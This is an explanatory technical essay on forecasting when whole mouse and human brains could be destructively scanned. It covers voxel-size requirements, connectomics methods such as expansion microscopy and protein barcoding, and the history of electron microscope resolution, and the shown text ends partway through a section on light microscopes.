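# Forecasting when a whole brain can be destructively scanned, from trends in microscopy

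## What is a destructive brain scan, and what must a forecast of one estimate?

A destructive brain scan records the structure of a preserved brain and destroys the brain as it does so. Technicians cut the tissue into very thin layers, or wear it away one layer at a time, and take a microscope image of each layer. They then stack the images into a three-dimensional picture detailed enough to show which nerve cells connect to which. Research groups have done this for the whole nervous system of a millimetre-long worm and the whole brain of a fruit fly, but they are much further from doing it for a whole mammalian brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed by 2025 was one cubic millimetre. The largest human piece was about the same size, which is less than a millionth of a human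 brain. Forecasts of whole-brain scanning estimate when whole mouse and human brains could be scanned.

The cells of interest are mainly neurons, which carry electrical signals. A neuron has a cell body, typically about ten micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), and long, thin branches. Its dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and its axon carries signals away, sometimes right across the brain. Neurons signal to each other at junctions called synapses, many of which sit on dendritic spines, small stubs joined to the dendrite by a narrow neck. These necks and the thinnest axons can be 50 nanometres wide or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), according to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), known in the field as the roadmap. Synapses are also densely packed. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah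 and colleagues, 2024) gives 7.4 per cubic micrometre in the fly and fewer than one in mammalian cortex. A scan therefore has to trace branches that may be 200,000 times longer than they are wide through a dense tangle of similar branches.

The most ambitious reason for wanting such a scan is whole-brain emulation, which is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain did. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would contain the memory, or report that it had none. Once someone has traced the images, a scan yields a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous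 system and the synapses between them, but not an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom count a complete scan as a milestone on the way to emulation.

### From preserved tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians first preserve the tissue with chemicals or by freezing it, ideally straight after death, before its fine structure decays. They then stain it, because unstained cell membranes hardly show up in an electron microscope. Heavy metals such as osmium bind to the membranes and supply the contrast. Next, technicians soak the tissue in liquid resin and harden it into a block. The resin has to spread evenly, because a diamond knife will not cut smoothly through a block that is harder in some places than in others.

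There are two ways to take the block apart. One is to slice it and keep the slices, for instance on a long reel of tape, as a prototype machine described by Sandberg and Bostrom already did. Researchers can then image every slice coarsely and return at full resolution only where they need to. The other is to image the exposed face of the block, remove the top few tens of nanometres with a knife or an ion beam, and image the new face. This avoids handling fragile slices, but removing a layer destroys it, so the microscope must first record the whole layer finely enough to trace the thinnest branch in it.

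Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018), in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila*, cut the brain of one female fruit fly into 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and kept the slices. They successfully imaged all but 12. The image of a single slice measured roughly 187,500 by 87,500 pixels, too large for one camera image, so the microscopes took about 21 million camera images in total, which came to 106 terabytes. Software stitched the images of each slice into a mosaic and then aligned the mosaics with one another, correcting for folds and distortions. About 3% of the camera images were unusable, which is a good result, but anyone tracing a neuron will still occasionally meet a gap.

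Tracing is the last step and has been the slowest. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a rate of one to two hours per cubic micrometre for tracing by hand. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would take over a billion hours. Software now does the first pass, called segmentation, by marking each cell's boundary through the image stack. People then find and fix its mistakes, which is called proofreading. To proofread the fly brain, Dorkenwald and colleagues relied on an online community of fly researchers, central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers from the public. Their connectome came out six years after the images and is incomplete. Virtual Fly Brain's *How many neurons are in the fly brain?*, an undated reference page, reports that about 94% of the sending sides of synapses are attached to a known neuron but only about 45% of the receiving sides are, because these are mostly on fine twigs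 that got less proofreading.

A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that swells in water, pulling structures apart until the microscope can resolve them. The sequence of steps is much the same as with electron microscopy.

### Why the roadmap chose a dead brain

Sandberg and Bostrom call destructive scanning the technologically simplest approach, mostly because a living brain is so hard to image. In cats, each pulse of blood shifts brain tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres, thousands of times the width of a thin axon, and breathing shifts it further. The tissue may hold still for as little as 5 to 20 milliseconds at a time. A scanner outside the head would also have to work across about 150 millimetres without harming or disturbing the person. X-rays would do too much harm, since an X-ray microscope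 that resolves 50 nanometres delivers more radiation than it takes to kill yeast cells. Magnetic resonance imaging was the only non-invasive method that seemed workable even in principle, but the diffusion of water molecules limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, roughly 150 times too coarse for the thinnest axons.

The roadmap also considers using a trillion nanomachines to record from inside the brain, but the fibre network to carry their data would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41% of the brain's normal blood volume. Another option is for surgeons to replace the brain piece by piece with artificial parts. The roadmap argues that destructive scanning should come before this, because any technology able to scan a working brain and connect itself to it could more easily take a dead one apart. This argument does not depend on the instruments available in 2008.

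A destructive scan cannot record brain activity because the brain is dead. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this limitation because they think it very unlikely that an emulation needs the brain's momentary electrical state. Zanichelli and colleagues also want recordings of activity, made before the scan while the animal is alive, to determine what the wiring alone does not. They agree with Sandberg and Bostrom about the scan itself. Because fixed tissue can stay under a microscope for as long as the job takes, they regard mapping a mammal's brain as difficult but not fundamentally limited in the way that recording all its activity appears to be.

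### Resolution, voxel size, throughput and cost

Claims about progress in scanning mix up four quantities. Resolution is the smallest separation at which a microscope can tell two structures apart. Voxel size is the size of the image's three-dimensional pixels. Papers often report voxel size, and readers can mistake it for resolution, but dividing a blurred image into smaller voxels does not sharpen it. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) compare microscopes by voxel size because many key studies never measured resolution, and they warn that the results are best cases.

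Voxels are often not cubes. In the fly scan, each was 4 nanometres wide in the plane of the slice (the lateral direction) and 40 deep (the axial direction), because the thickness of the slice sets the depth. The roadmap's requirement of 5×5×50 nanometres has the same proportions. Whether images are good enough to trace also depends on contrast and noise, and Zheng and colleagues say the only way to find out is to try tracing them.

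Throughput is the amount imaged per unit of time, in voxels per second or cubic millimetres per month. Published speeds can overstate how fast a brain would be imaged. The faster of the fly team's microscopes recorded about 50 million pixels per second while imaging a slice, but only about 27 million when the time for changing samples is included. The overstatement can be larger with expansion microscopy, which swells tissue before imaging it. Collins and colleagues list a light microscope that covers 3,707 cubic millimetres a month, but they assume tissue swollen 24-fold in every direction to reach the necessary detail. Such tissue takes up 13,824 times its original volume, so the microscope would image only about 0.27 cubic millimetres of original tissue a month.

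A faster microscope can image less tissue per dollar. In the same comparison, a $4 million electron microscope with 61 beams is only about 3.4 times as fast as a modified second-hand one costing $250,000. Microscopes may also be a small part of the total cost. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) attributes more than 95% of the projected cost of a mouse connectome to proofreading. Payne's organisation, the non-profit E11 Bio, is developing a method to reduce proofreading and so has an interest in that figure, but the figure draws on estimates from the Wellcome Trust, a research funder.

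### How long a scan takes

The imaging time follows from a single division:

**scan time = brain volume ÷ (voxel volume × voxels per second per machine × number of machines × share of time running)**

Scanning one cubic millimetre of tissue with voxels of 5×5×40 nanometres requires recording 10¹⁵ voxels, because each voxel has a volume of 1,000 cubic nanometres and a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres. A machine that records 100 million voxels per second would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, without a break. If it ran only half the time, it would take 231 days, and ten machines running on the same schedule would take 23 days.

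Cubic voxels of 10 nanometres a side have the same volume and would take as long to scan, although the images would look different. Halving a voxel's length in all three directions multiplies the scan time by eight, so a forecaster who requires smaller voxels just to be safe can move the predicted date decades later.

The round numbers are fairly close to current practice. Collins and colleagues cite an estimate that four customised electron microscopes, running 65% of the time, could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days with voxels of 3.6×3.6×45 nanometres. Working backwards through the formula gives about 200 million voxels per second for each machine. The estimate is a projection from the machines' speed; nobody had yet completed such a run.

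The formula covers only imaging. It assumes that slices arrive as fast as the microscopes can image them, but the same authors estimate that one slicing machine of a published design would need 8.56 years for a mouse brain. Tracing and proofreading need separate estimates. If researchers image only part of the tissue at full resolution, the volume to enter is that part plus a smaller allowance for the lower-resolution scan of the rest.

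### How big the brains are

The formula includes brain volume, but published figures for the fruit fly differ more than fourfold, so comparisons with the mouse vary too. Collins and colleagues put the mouse brain at about 28,571 times the volume of the fly's, while Payne puts it at about 6,500 times.

The two ratios almost certainly use different volumes for the fly brain. Collins and colleagues get 28,571 by dividing 500 cubic millimetres for the mouse by 0.0175 for the fly. In Dorkenwald and colleagues, 0.0175 is the volume of the fly's neuropil only, the tangle of branches and synapses without the cell bodies that lie mostly around the outside. The 28,571 therefore compares a whole mouse brain with part of a fly brain. Zheng and colleagues give about 0.08 cubic millimetres for the whole fly brain, which makes the ratio 6,250. Payne does not state the inputs, but Payne's ratio is close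 enough to this to suggest that it compares whole brains. That is the right comparison for scan time, because the microscope has to image the cell bodies too. Anyone who scaled up a fly brain's scan time by 28,571 would overstate the time for a mouse by a factor of about 4.6.

The figure of 0.08 cubic millimetres for the fly brain is rough. The fly team's slices measured about 750 by 350 micrometres and the brain was about 250 micrometres deep, and a box of that size holds only 0.066 cubic millimetres. If those dimensions are right, the mouse brain is more than 7,600 times larger. The mouse figure is also uncertain, since Sandberg and Bostrom use about 1,000 cubic millimetres, double the number in Collins and colleagues.

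| Animal | Neurons | Volume (mm³) | What the volume covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002–0.006 | whole body |
| Fruit fly (adult female) | 139,255 | about 0.08 | whole brain; neuropil alone is 0.0175 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 | whole brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200,000 | whole brain |

The neuron counts are also uncertain. The fly's 139,255 comes from the connectome of one animal and leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Virtual Fly Brain considers it the best-supported single figure, but notes that the preprint of the same study gave 127,978. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reports 199,380, based on breaking the tissue down into loose nuclei and counting a sample, and nobody has explained the gap. The mouse and human counts in the table also come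 from this nuclei-counting method and are the ones neuroscientists usually quote. Rounder numbers are common too. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues equate a million mouse neurons with about 1% of the brain, which implies a total of 100 million.

These doubts matter little for imaging time, because the formula doesn't include the number of neurons. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly but at least 6,000 times the brain volume, since its neurons take up far more room. Scaling up the imaging time for a fly by the number of neurons would therefore underestimate the time for a mouse by a factor of more than ten.

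## How fine must the images be?

The voxel size required depends on how much detail an emulation has to include. A model of how brain regions connect would need only coarse images, while one that tracked every protein would need chemical data that ordinary microscope images do not contain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007.

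### Eleven levels of detail

| Level | Name | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, connected in the way typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Neurons that fire, and synapses whose state changes |
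| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they sit |
| 10 | Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
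| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models lower in the table need more computing power but less understanding. To build one at level 1, programmers would have to know what each part of the mind computes. At level 10 they could rely on well-known physics, but they would need data on every molecule. The table helps only if modellers can stop at some level and ignore all finer detail without changing how the modelled brain behaves. The roadmap calls this assumption scale separation.

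An informal poll at the workshop put the stopping point at levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Another two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, although mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual's brain, but that fully accounting for ion channels, chemical signalling inside cells and the randomness of synapses would probably require level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for individuality at level 5.

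This is weak evidence for a number the whole forecast depends on. The roadmap names only thirteen participants and does not say how many held the majority view. Which biological details a faithful emulation needs is still a central unresolved question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

The participants also agreed on a scanning resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres for levels 4 to 6. Using one figure for all three is odd, because level 4 mostly requires the wiring, which images of cell membranes can show, while level 6 requires the concentrations of chemicals, which those images cannot show at any resolution. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge this in their chapter on scanning, where they write that finer images would be of limited use for anything more detailed than level 5 and that researchers would need ways to map molecules instead. So a forecaster who agrees with Fiala, or with the two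 participants who wanted levels 8 and 9, needs a second forecast, for molecular mapping, rather than smaller voxels in the first.

### Where 5×5×50 nanometres comes from

The roadmap goes from the 50-nanometre width of the thinnest axons and spine necks to imaging "on the order of the 5 nanometer scale" without explaining why the images must be ten times finer. The finer scale is needed because the stain darkens only the membranes, so an axon in cross-section looks like a small ring packed among other rings. To follow it, a person or a program has to distinguish the pale middle from the dark wall, a membrane less than ten nanometres thick. With voxels 5 nanometres wide, a 50-nanometre axon is ten voxels across, with one or two for each wall and the rest for the inside. With voxels 25 nanometres wide, it is two voxels across, and the wall and middle blend into grey.

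Kenneth Hayworth, who took part in the workshop and was then developing slicing machines at Harvard, later made the same argument explicitly in *Electron Imaging Technology for Whole Brain Neural Circuit Mapping* (2012). He concluded that seeing the finest branches as tubes takes a resolution of about 10 nanometres or less. The two figures agree if the roadmap's 5 nanometres is a voxel size, because an image needs at least two voxels for every distance it has to resolve. Sandberg and Bostrom use the figure both ways, calling it a resolution when they report the poll and a voxel size when they count voxels. If they meant a resolution of 5 nanometres, the voxels would have to be about 2.5 nanometres wide, and a brain would contain four times as many.

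None of this reasoning supports the 50-nanometre depth. The roadmap specifies 5 nanometres "at least in two directions" and describes 50-nanometre slices as typical of tracing studies, so the depth reflects how thinly people could cut tissue in 2008.

### Are 50-nanometre slices too thick?

Hayworth argues that 50-nanometre slices are too thick. A neuron's finest branches shrink to about 40 nanometres in places, and researchers had found it difficult to follow them reliably over long distances through slices of that thickness. For example, an axon 40 nanometres wide that runs at 30 degrees to the plane of the slices shifts about 87 nanometres sideways between the surface of one slice and the surface of the next. Its outline on each surface is only 80 nanometres long, so the two outlines do not overlap, and the tracer has to guess which nearby outline is the right one. With layers 10 nanometres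 deep, the same axon would shift only 17 nanometres, and the outlines would mostly overlap.

Layers that thin are possible with a focused ion beam. Hayworth cites voxels of 5×5×10 nanometres made this way, and one demonstration at 5×5×5, and expects software to trace such images very reliably. But the beam stays in focus over only a few tens of micrometres, so it works only on tiny blocks. Hayworth proposed first cutting the brain into strips 20 micrometres thick with a heated, oiled diamond knife. In tests on small samples, the finest branches could be followed across the cuts. A human brain would yield more than 30 million pieces, and Hayworth calls the full project impractical.

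Most large projects since then have continued to use slices. Collins and colleagues list voxels of 4×4×40 nanometres for a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, 4×4×33 for a cubic millimetre of human brain, and 3.6×3.6×45 for a newer and faster microscope. These voxels are narrower than the roadmap specified, but only slightly shallower. Each has about half the volume of the roadmap's, which roughly doubles the number to record.

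The fly connectome was traced from 40-nanometre slices, so slices about this thick can work. It has gaps on the fine twigs, where Hayworth's argument predicts problems, but less thorough proofreading could also explain the gaps.

Collins and colleagues count a method as potentially good enough if its voxels are smaller than 18 nanometres in every direction, or smaller than 13×13×46 nanometres. By this standard, the roadmap's voxels are much narrower than they need to be and slightly too deep. The limits are assumptions based on the voxel sizes at which several groups have traced neurons. Collins and colleagues did not test them directly by degrading images step by step until tracing failed. The three large electron microscope datasets in their table also cannot show that 13 nanometres is narrow enough, because all three used voxels 4 nanometres wide or less. The comparison is not wholly independent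 of the roadmap, because two of the comparison's three authors, Todd Huffman and Randal Koene, were at the 2007 workshop.

### Tracing neurons in swollen tissue

A better test of coarser images comes from expansion microscopy. An ordinary light microscope resolves 200 to 300 nanometres at best, which is far too coarse for a 50-nanometre axon. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) got around this limit by swelling mouse brain tissue about 16-fold in every direction, using a method they call LICONN.

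It uses three gels. The team first pumps a fixative containing one of the gel's ingredients through the mouse's blood vessels, then slices the brain and treats it so that its proteins bind to the gel. The first gel forms throughout the tissue. Heat and chemicals loosen the tissue's structure, and the gel swells about fourfold. A second gel, which does not swell, holds everything in place while a third forms and swells the sample again. Finally, a fluorescent dye stains proteins of all kinds.

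The microscope resolves about 280 nanometres laterally and 730 axially. Dividing by the expansion factor gives about 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue, and the team recorded voxels of about 10×10×25 nanometres to match. The lateral resolution is twice as coarse as Hayworth's limit, but it probably suffices here because the dye, unlike a membrane stain, makes cells bright and leaves dark gaps around them. A tracer can therefore follow a bright thread without seeing its membrane.

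To measure tracing accuracy, Tavakoli and colleagues used mice in which some neurons made a fluorescent protein that revealed their true paths. Two people who could not see this protein traced 37 stretches of axon, 880 micrometres in total, and the version they agreed on had one error. That is 1.1 errors per millimetre, though one error is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Axons can run for many millimetres, so at this rate the tracing of a long one would usually contain several errors.

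The tracers had more trouble with spines, finding 259 of 289 (90%) on dendrites in the hippocampus. In a separate check in the cortex, an expert could connect 93% of spine heads to a dendrite. On the spiny dendrites the team examined, about 90% of synapses were on spine heads, so missing 7% to 10% of the spines means missing nearly as large a share of the connections.

Software traced neurons nearly as well as people did. In a block of hippocampus of about 84,000 cubic micrometres, automatic segmentation correctly followed 92.8% of the paths that people had traced by hand, and proofreading raised this to 95.6%. After proofreading, no axon or dendrite trunk remained broken, and nearly all the remaining errors involved spines. Tavakoli and colleagues rate the automatic result as comparable to the best from electron microscopy. Their largest volume was only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre,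 so the experiment provides evidence about resolution but little about scale.

For this block the team used shallower voxels, of 9.7×9.7×13 nanometres. Each has a volume of 1,223 cubic nanometres, close to the roadmap's 1,250. The workshop's figure therefore gives about the right number of voxels for this method, which nobody at the workshop was considering, even though the two kinds of voxel have very different shapes.

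LICONN can also mark chosen proteins with antibodies, which helps with structures too small to see. Some neurons connect electrically through gap junctions. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the two membranes at a gap junction are 2 nanometres apart, which a scan at 5 nanometres cannot resolve. Tavakoli and colleagues located gap junctions by marking a protein in them, but the cells were astrocytes, which are support cells, not neurons.

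### Giving each neuron its own colour code

Fine voxels are needed largely because neighbouring neurons look alike. If each neuron carried its own label, a tracer could tell two touching branches apart even where the boundary between them was blurred. Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, is developing such labels under the name PRISM.

In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) injected a mixture of viruses into a mouse's hippocampus. Each virus carried the gene for one of 18 proteins that spread throughout a neuron. Because several viruses infect each neuron at random, each neuron makes a random subset of the proteins. The team then expanded the tissue fivefold, stained it with antibodies for a few proteins at a time, and identified which of the 18 each neuron contained. In principle, the 18 proteins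 can form 262,143 different combinations.

The voxels measured 35×35×80 nanometres, about 78 times the volume of the roadmap's. The team imaged about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. With the codes, software traced labelled neurons eight times as far before making an error as it did with a single fluorescent protein. It could also rejoin branches across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres, which matters when slices are missing.

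These results are promising, but they do not show that anyone can map a whole brain with such large voxels. Park and colleagues labelled only some of the neurons, so the software never had to trace all of them. They also compared tracing with and without codes at only one voxel size, and did not test how large the voxels could get before tracing failed. The images may also be less sharp than the voxel size suggests. If the microscope resolved 280 nanometres, as the one used for LICONN did, fivefold expansion would let it resolve details down to only 56 nanometres, which is wider than the thinnest axons.

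The codes are also less distinctive than the number of possible codes suggests. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that 80% of the cells they checked had a unique code, and that each protein appeared in about 20% of cells. If the proteins appeared independently, two random neurons would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of sharing a code. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so each would share its code with dozens of others, and software can wrongly join branches with matching codes.

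Payne plans to reach millions or billions of codes and to combine them with LICONN, which would mean returning to finer voxels. A further obstacle for human brains is that the viruses have to infect living neurons, so nobody can add the codes to a brain that is already preserved.

### Counting the voxels in a human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom give two counts of the voxels in a human brain at 5×5×50 nanometres. They use 1.1×10²¹ when estimating the imaging time and 1.4×10²¹ in the conclusion of the same chapter. At 1,250 cubic nanometres per voxel, the lower count fills about 1.4 litres, a normal size for a human brain, while the higher count fills 1.75 litres, which is too big, so the lower count fits their assumptions. The higher count would be right for a 1.4-litre brain in slices 40 nanometres thick, the thickness they list for their preferred slicing machine, so it may come from an earlier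 version of the calculation.

The table below uses a brain volume of 1.2 litres, taken from Collins and colleagues. At that volume, the roadmap's count falls to just under 10²¹.

| Basis for the voxel size | Voxel (nm) | Voxels in a human brain | Compared with the roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion beam, finest demonstration | 5×5×5 | 9.6×10²¹ | 10 times as many |
| Ion beam, Hayworth's proposal | 5×5×10 | 4.8×10²¹ | 5 times as many |
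| Slices, cubic millimetre of mouse brain | 4×4×40 | 1.9×10²¹ | twice as many |
| LICONN, automatic tracing test | 9.7×9.7×13 | 9.8×10²⁰ | about the same |
| Roadmap | 5×5×50 | 9.6×10²⁰ | – |
| LICONN, largest volume | 9.7×9.7×25.9 | 4.9×10²⁰ | half |
| Assumed limit, equal sides | 18×18×18 | 2.1×10²⁰ | about a fifth |
| Assumed limit, unequal sides | 13×13×46 | 1.5×10²⁰ | about a sixth |
| PRISM | 35×35×80 | 1.2×10¹⁹ | about 1/78 |

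The last row overstates the saving, because PRISM has to measure 18 proteins in every voxel. That makes about 2.2×10²⁰ measurements for a human brain, slightly more than a single-colour scan with 18-nanometre voxels would need. Collins and colleagues estimate that the single-colour scan would produce about 206 exabytes (206 million terabytes) of raw data at one byte per voxel.

Far fewer voxels would be needed if the workshop's two optimists about coarser models were right. The roadmap describes a light microscope that images at 0.3-micrometre resolution in slices 0.5 micrometres thick, and suggests it could help map the connections between minicolumns, which are small groups of neurons in the cortex. At that resolution, a human brain would contain about 2.7×10¹⁶ voxels, some 36,000 times fewer than at 5×5×50 nanometres. However, the images would be far too coarse to follow the thinnest axons.

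Among the methods meant to trace every neuron, the highest voxel count in the table is about 60 times the lowest. Scanning a brain at 5 nanometres in every direction therefore requires about six more doublings of imaging speed than scanning it at 13×13×46 nanometres.

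## When did microscopes become sharp enough, and what does extending the trend show?

Electron microscopes could resolve 10 nanometres by 1939, roughly the resolution needed within a single image to trace the thinnest axons. Extending the trend in their best resolution to predict when brain scans will become possible therefore gives a date in the past. Fine resolution in depth is harder to achieve, because in most large scans it still depends on how thinly a knife can cut. Light microscopes reached a usable resolution only recently, after researchers began to swell the tissue.

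### Electron microscopes since 1931

A microscope can't easily separate details much smaller than the wavelength it uses, and for visible light the limit is about 200 nanometres. Electrons also behave as waves, which Ernst Ruska calculated were about 100,000 times shorter than light waves. Ruska built the first electron microscope in Berlin in 1931, while working under the engineer Max Knoll. It magnified only about 14 times, and its beam burnt metal grids to cinders.

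Knoll and Ruska still published a forecast the next year. Ruska (1986) recalls in *The Development of the Electron Microscope and of Electron Microscopy* that they put the wavelength of electrons at 75,000 volts, about 0.0044 nanometres, into the standard formula for light microscopes. Dividing by the angle over which their lens collected electrons, 0.02 radians, gave a resolution limit of 0.22 nanometres. Most experts thought this was unrealistic, but microscopes reached it about 40 years later, though the calculation could not predict when they would.

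Ruska's second instrument, finished in late 1933, magnified 12,000 times and outperformed light microscopes. An iron casing concentrated each lens's magnetic field in a short gap, which made the lens much stronger. Siemens delivered its first production model in 1939. The encyclopedia entry *Ruska, Ernst (1906-1988)* gives the company's commercial instrument a resolution of 10 nanometres.

The next obstacle was the lenses. In 1936 the physicist Otto Scherzer showed that round electron lenses always blur the image, which limits resolution to about 100 wavelengths, according to *From Micrometer to Sub-Angstroem Resolution*, a conference abstract from MCM 2017. In 1947 he proposed adding non-round lens elements whose errors cancel the blur, but engineers took half a century to build a corrector that improved a microscope's resolution. *Aberration correction in electron microscopy and spectroscopy*,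 by Krivanek (2021), who built some of the first successful correctors, shows that ordinary microscopes running at 100,000 volts stopped improving in the 1970s, at almost exactly Scherzer's 100 wavelengths.

In July 1997 an aberration corrector improved one microscope's resolution from 0.24 to about 0.12 nanometres, according to *Longlasting struggle to achieve atomic-resolution microscopy by correcting the aberrations*. By 2009 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had reached 0.05 nanometres, according to Physics Today's *Electron microscope attains 50-picometer resolution* (2009). Researchers have since combined correctors with ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs the image from many overlapping scattering patterns. Krivanek estimates the resulting resolution at about ten wavelengths.

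| Year | Best resolution (nm) | Instrument or specimen |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 10 | First Siemens production microscope |
| about 1972 | 0.22 | The limit Knoll and Ruska had calculated in 1932 |
| 1976 | 0.14 | Planes of atoms in a gold crystal |
| 1997 | 0.12 | Gallium arsenide, with a corrector |
| 2009 | 0.05 | Scanning microscope with a corrector |

The figures from the 1970s probably overstate how sharp microscopes were, because a regular pattern, such as the planes in a gold crystal, is easier to detect than two separate atoms. By Krivanek's measure, an ordinary 100,000-volt microscope of the time resolved only about 0.37 nanometres.

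### Fitting a line to the record

Forecasters usually plot the logarithm of resolution against the year, because steady percentage improvement then appears as a straight line. They fit the line, extend it, and read off the year when it reaches the required resolution.

Fitting the table by least squares, without the gold crystal, gives:

**log₁₀(resolution in nm) = 0.80 − 0.0315 × (year − 1939)**

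On this line, resolution improves tenfold every 32 years and twofold about every nine and a half. The strictest reading of the workshop's requirement is a resolution of 5 nanometres (a logarithm of 0.70), which the line reaches in about 1942. Replacing the figure for 1972 with Krivanek's 0.37 moves that date only to about 1945.

The fit is rough because it uses only four points, so the exact year is unreliable. But any reasonable choice of points would put the crossing long before the present, since the best microscopes of the 1970s were already more than ten times sharper than necessary.

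The same data show how badly such a line can predict. Between 1939 and 1972, the smallest resolvable distance halved about every 6 years. It did not quite halve over the next 25 years, then halved about every 9 or 10 years from 1997 to 2009. Extending the early trend from 1972 would have predicted 0.05 nanometres by 1985, 24 years before microscopes reached it. The trend broke because the lenses had reached a limit Scherzer identified in 1936, and it resumed when someone built the remedy.

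If the trend continues, resolution will reach 0.002 nanometres in about 2050. That is roughly the wavelength of the electrons in a 300,000-volt microscope, which sets the ultimate limit on such a microscope's resolution. APS Physics expected progress to slow, though no fundamental limit was close, while Krivanek saw no sign of a slowdown in 2021. This disagreement hardly matters for brain scanning, because a cell membrane is thousands of times thicker than 0.002 nanometres.

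### Depth has barely improved with knives

All these records describe detail within a flat image. In *The Expansion of Volume Electron Microscopy*, Gerhard quotes the microscopist Harald Hess as saying that a diamond knife cannot reliably cut slices thinner than about 40 to 50 nanometres. The slices for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, were 50 nanometres thick. Among the large projects that Collins and colleagues list, the thinnest slices were 33 nanometres thick and came from the cubic millimetre of human brain published in 2024.

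Slice thickness fell from 50 to 33 nanometres in 38 years, which amounts to halving about every 63 years. At that rate, knives would not cut 10-nanometre slices until about 2130. But ion beams were already removing layers that thin by 2012, as the last section described. The extrapolation goes wrong because it tracks only knives, and researchers who need thinner layers can switch to another tool.

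Switching to a sharper imaging method reduces the volume that can be imaged at once. The finest three-dimensional images that Gerhard lists come from tilting a slice in the microscope's beam and combining the views, which resolves 1 to 5 nanometres in every direction. This method images about one cubic micrometre at a time, and a mouse brain contains roughly 500 billion.

When electron microscopes became sharp enough depends on how thin the layers must be. If 40-nanometre slices are thin enough, as the fly connectome suggests, electron microscopes met the requirement in all three directions decades ago. If tracing needs 10-nanometre layers, as Hayworth argued, they met it within the last twenty years or so, but only in small blocks.

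### Why a record on a crystal does not apply to a brain

Microscopists set resolution records on thin, regular specimens that survive an intense beam, such as gold, silicon and gallium arsenide. Biological tissue is much more fragile. In the early 1930s, cotton fibres a micrometre thick quickly turned to carbon at a magnification of only 8,000, according to the historical account *Ernst Ruska*.

Ruska describes how microscopists later imaged a paraffin crystal that the beam needed for a normal exposure would have destroyed. They cooled the crystal to −269°C, took a very faint and noisy image, divided it into 400 patches and averaged them. The noise cancelled out and individual molecules appeared. Averaging worked because every patch of a crystal shows the same arrangement. Patches of brain all differ, so averaging them would erase the wiring that a scan is meant to record.

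Stained brain tissue in resin is tougher than paraffin, but the trade-off between sharpness and noise remains. Sandberg and Bostrom report a 2004 estimate for a 200-micrometre cube of tissue, imaged in a microscope with a built-in knife. Scanning it at 20 nanometres, with a signal about ten times stronger than the noise, would take about a day. Scanning it with 10-nanometre pixels and a signal a hundred times stronger than the noise would take about a year.

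The gap is roughly as expected. Halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels, and making the signal ten times clearer takes a hundred times as many electrons per pixel. Together, these changes make imaging take 400 times as long, or a little over a year. Labs therefore image brains far less sharply than their microscopes allow.

A forecast should use the resolution that a lab can maintain over the whole volume. At a magnification of 100,000, a picture 10 centimetres wide shows tissue only one micrometre across. A resolution record can be set with one good picture, but imaging a fly brain took 21 million, and each had to stay in focus and line up with its neighbours. In 2012, Hayworth wrote that the basic technology for imaging tissue finely enough already existed, but he compared applying it to a whole brain with the Apollo programme.

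### How light microscopes caught up

The resolution of light microscopes stayed at about 200 nanometres for more than a century. A trend line fitted in 1990 would have been flat and never reached the required resolution. Several inventions then got past the 200-nanometre limit in quite different ways.

Structured illumination projects a striped pattern onto the specimen. The stripes combine with fine details to produce coarser patterns that the microscope can resolve, and software reconstructs the details from those patterns. A version that also uses the response of dyes to very bright light reached a resolution of 50 nanometres in 2005, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that the light damages the sample.

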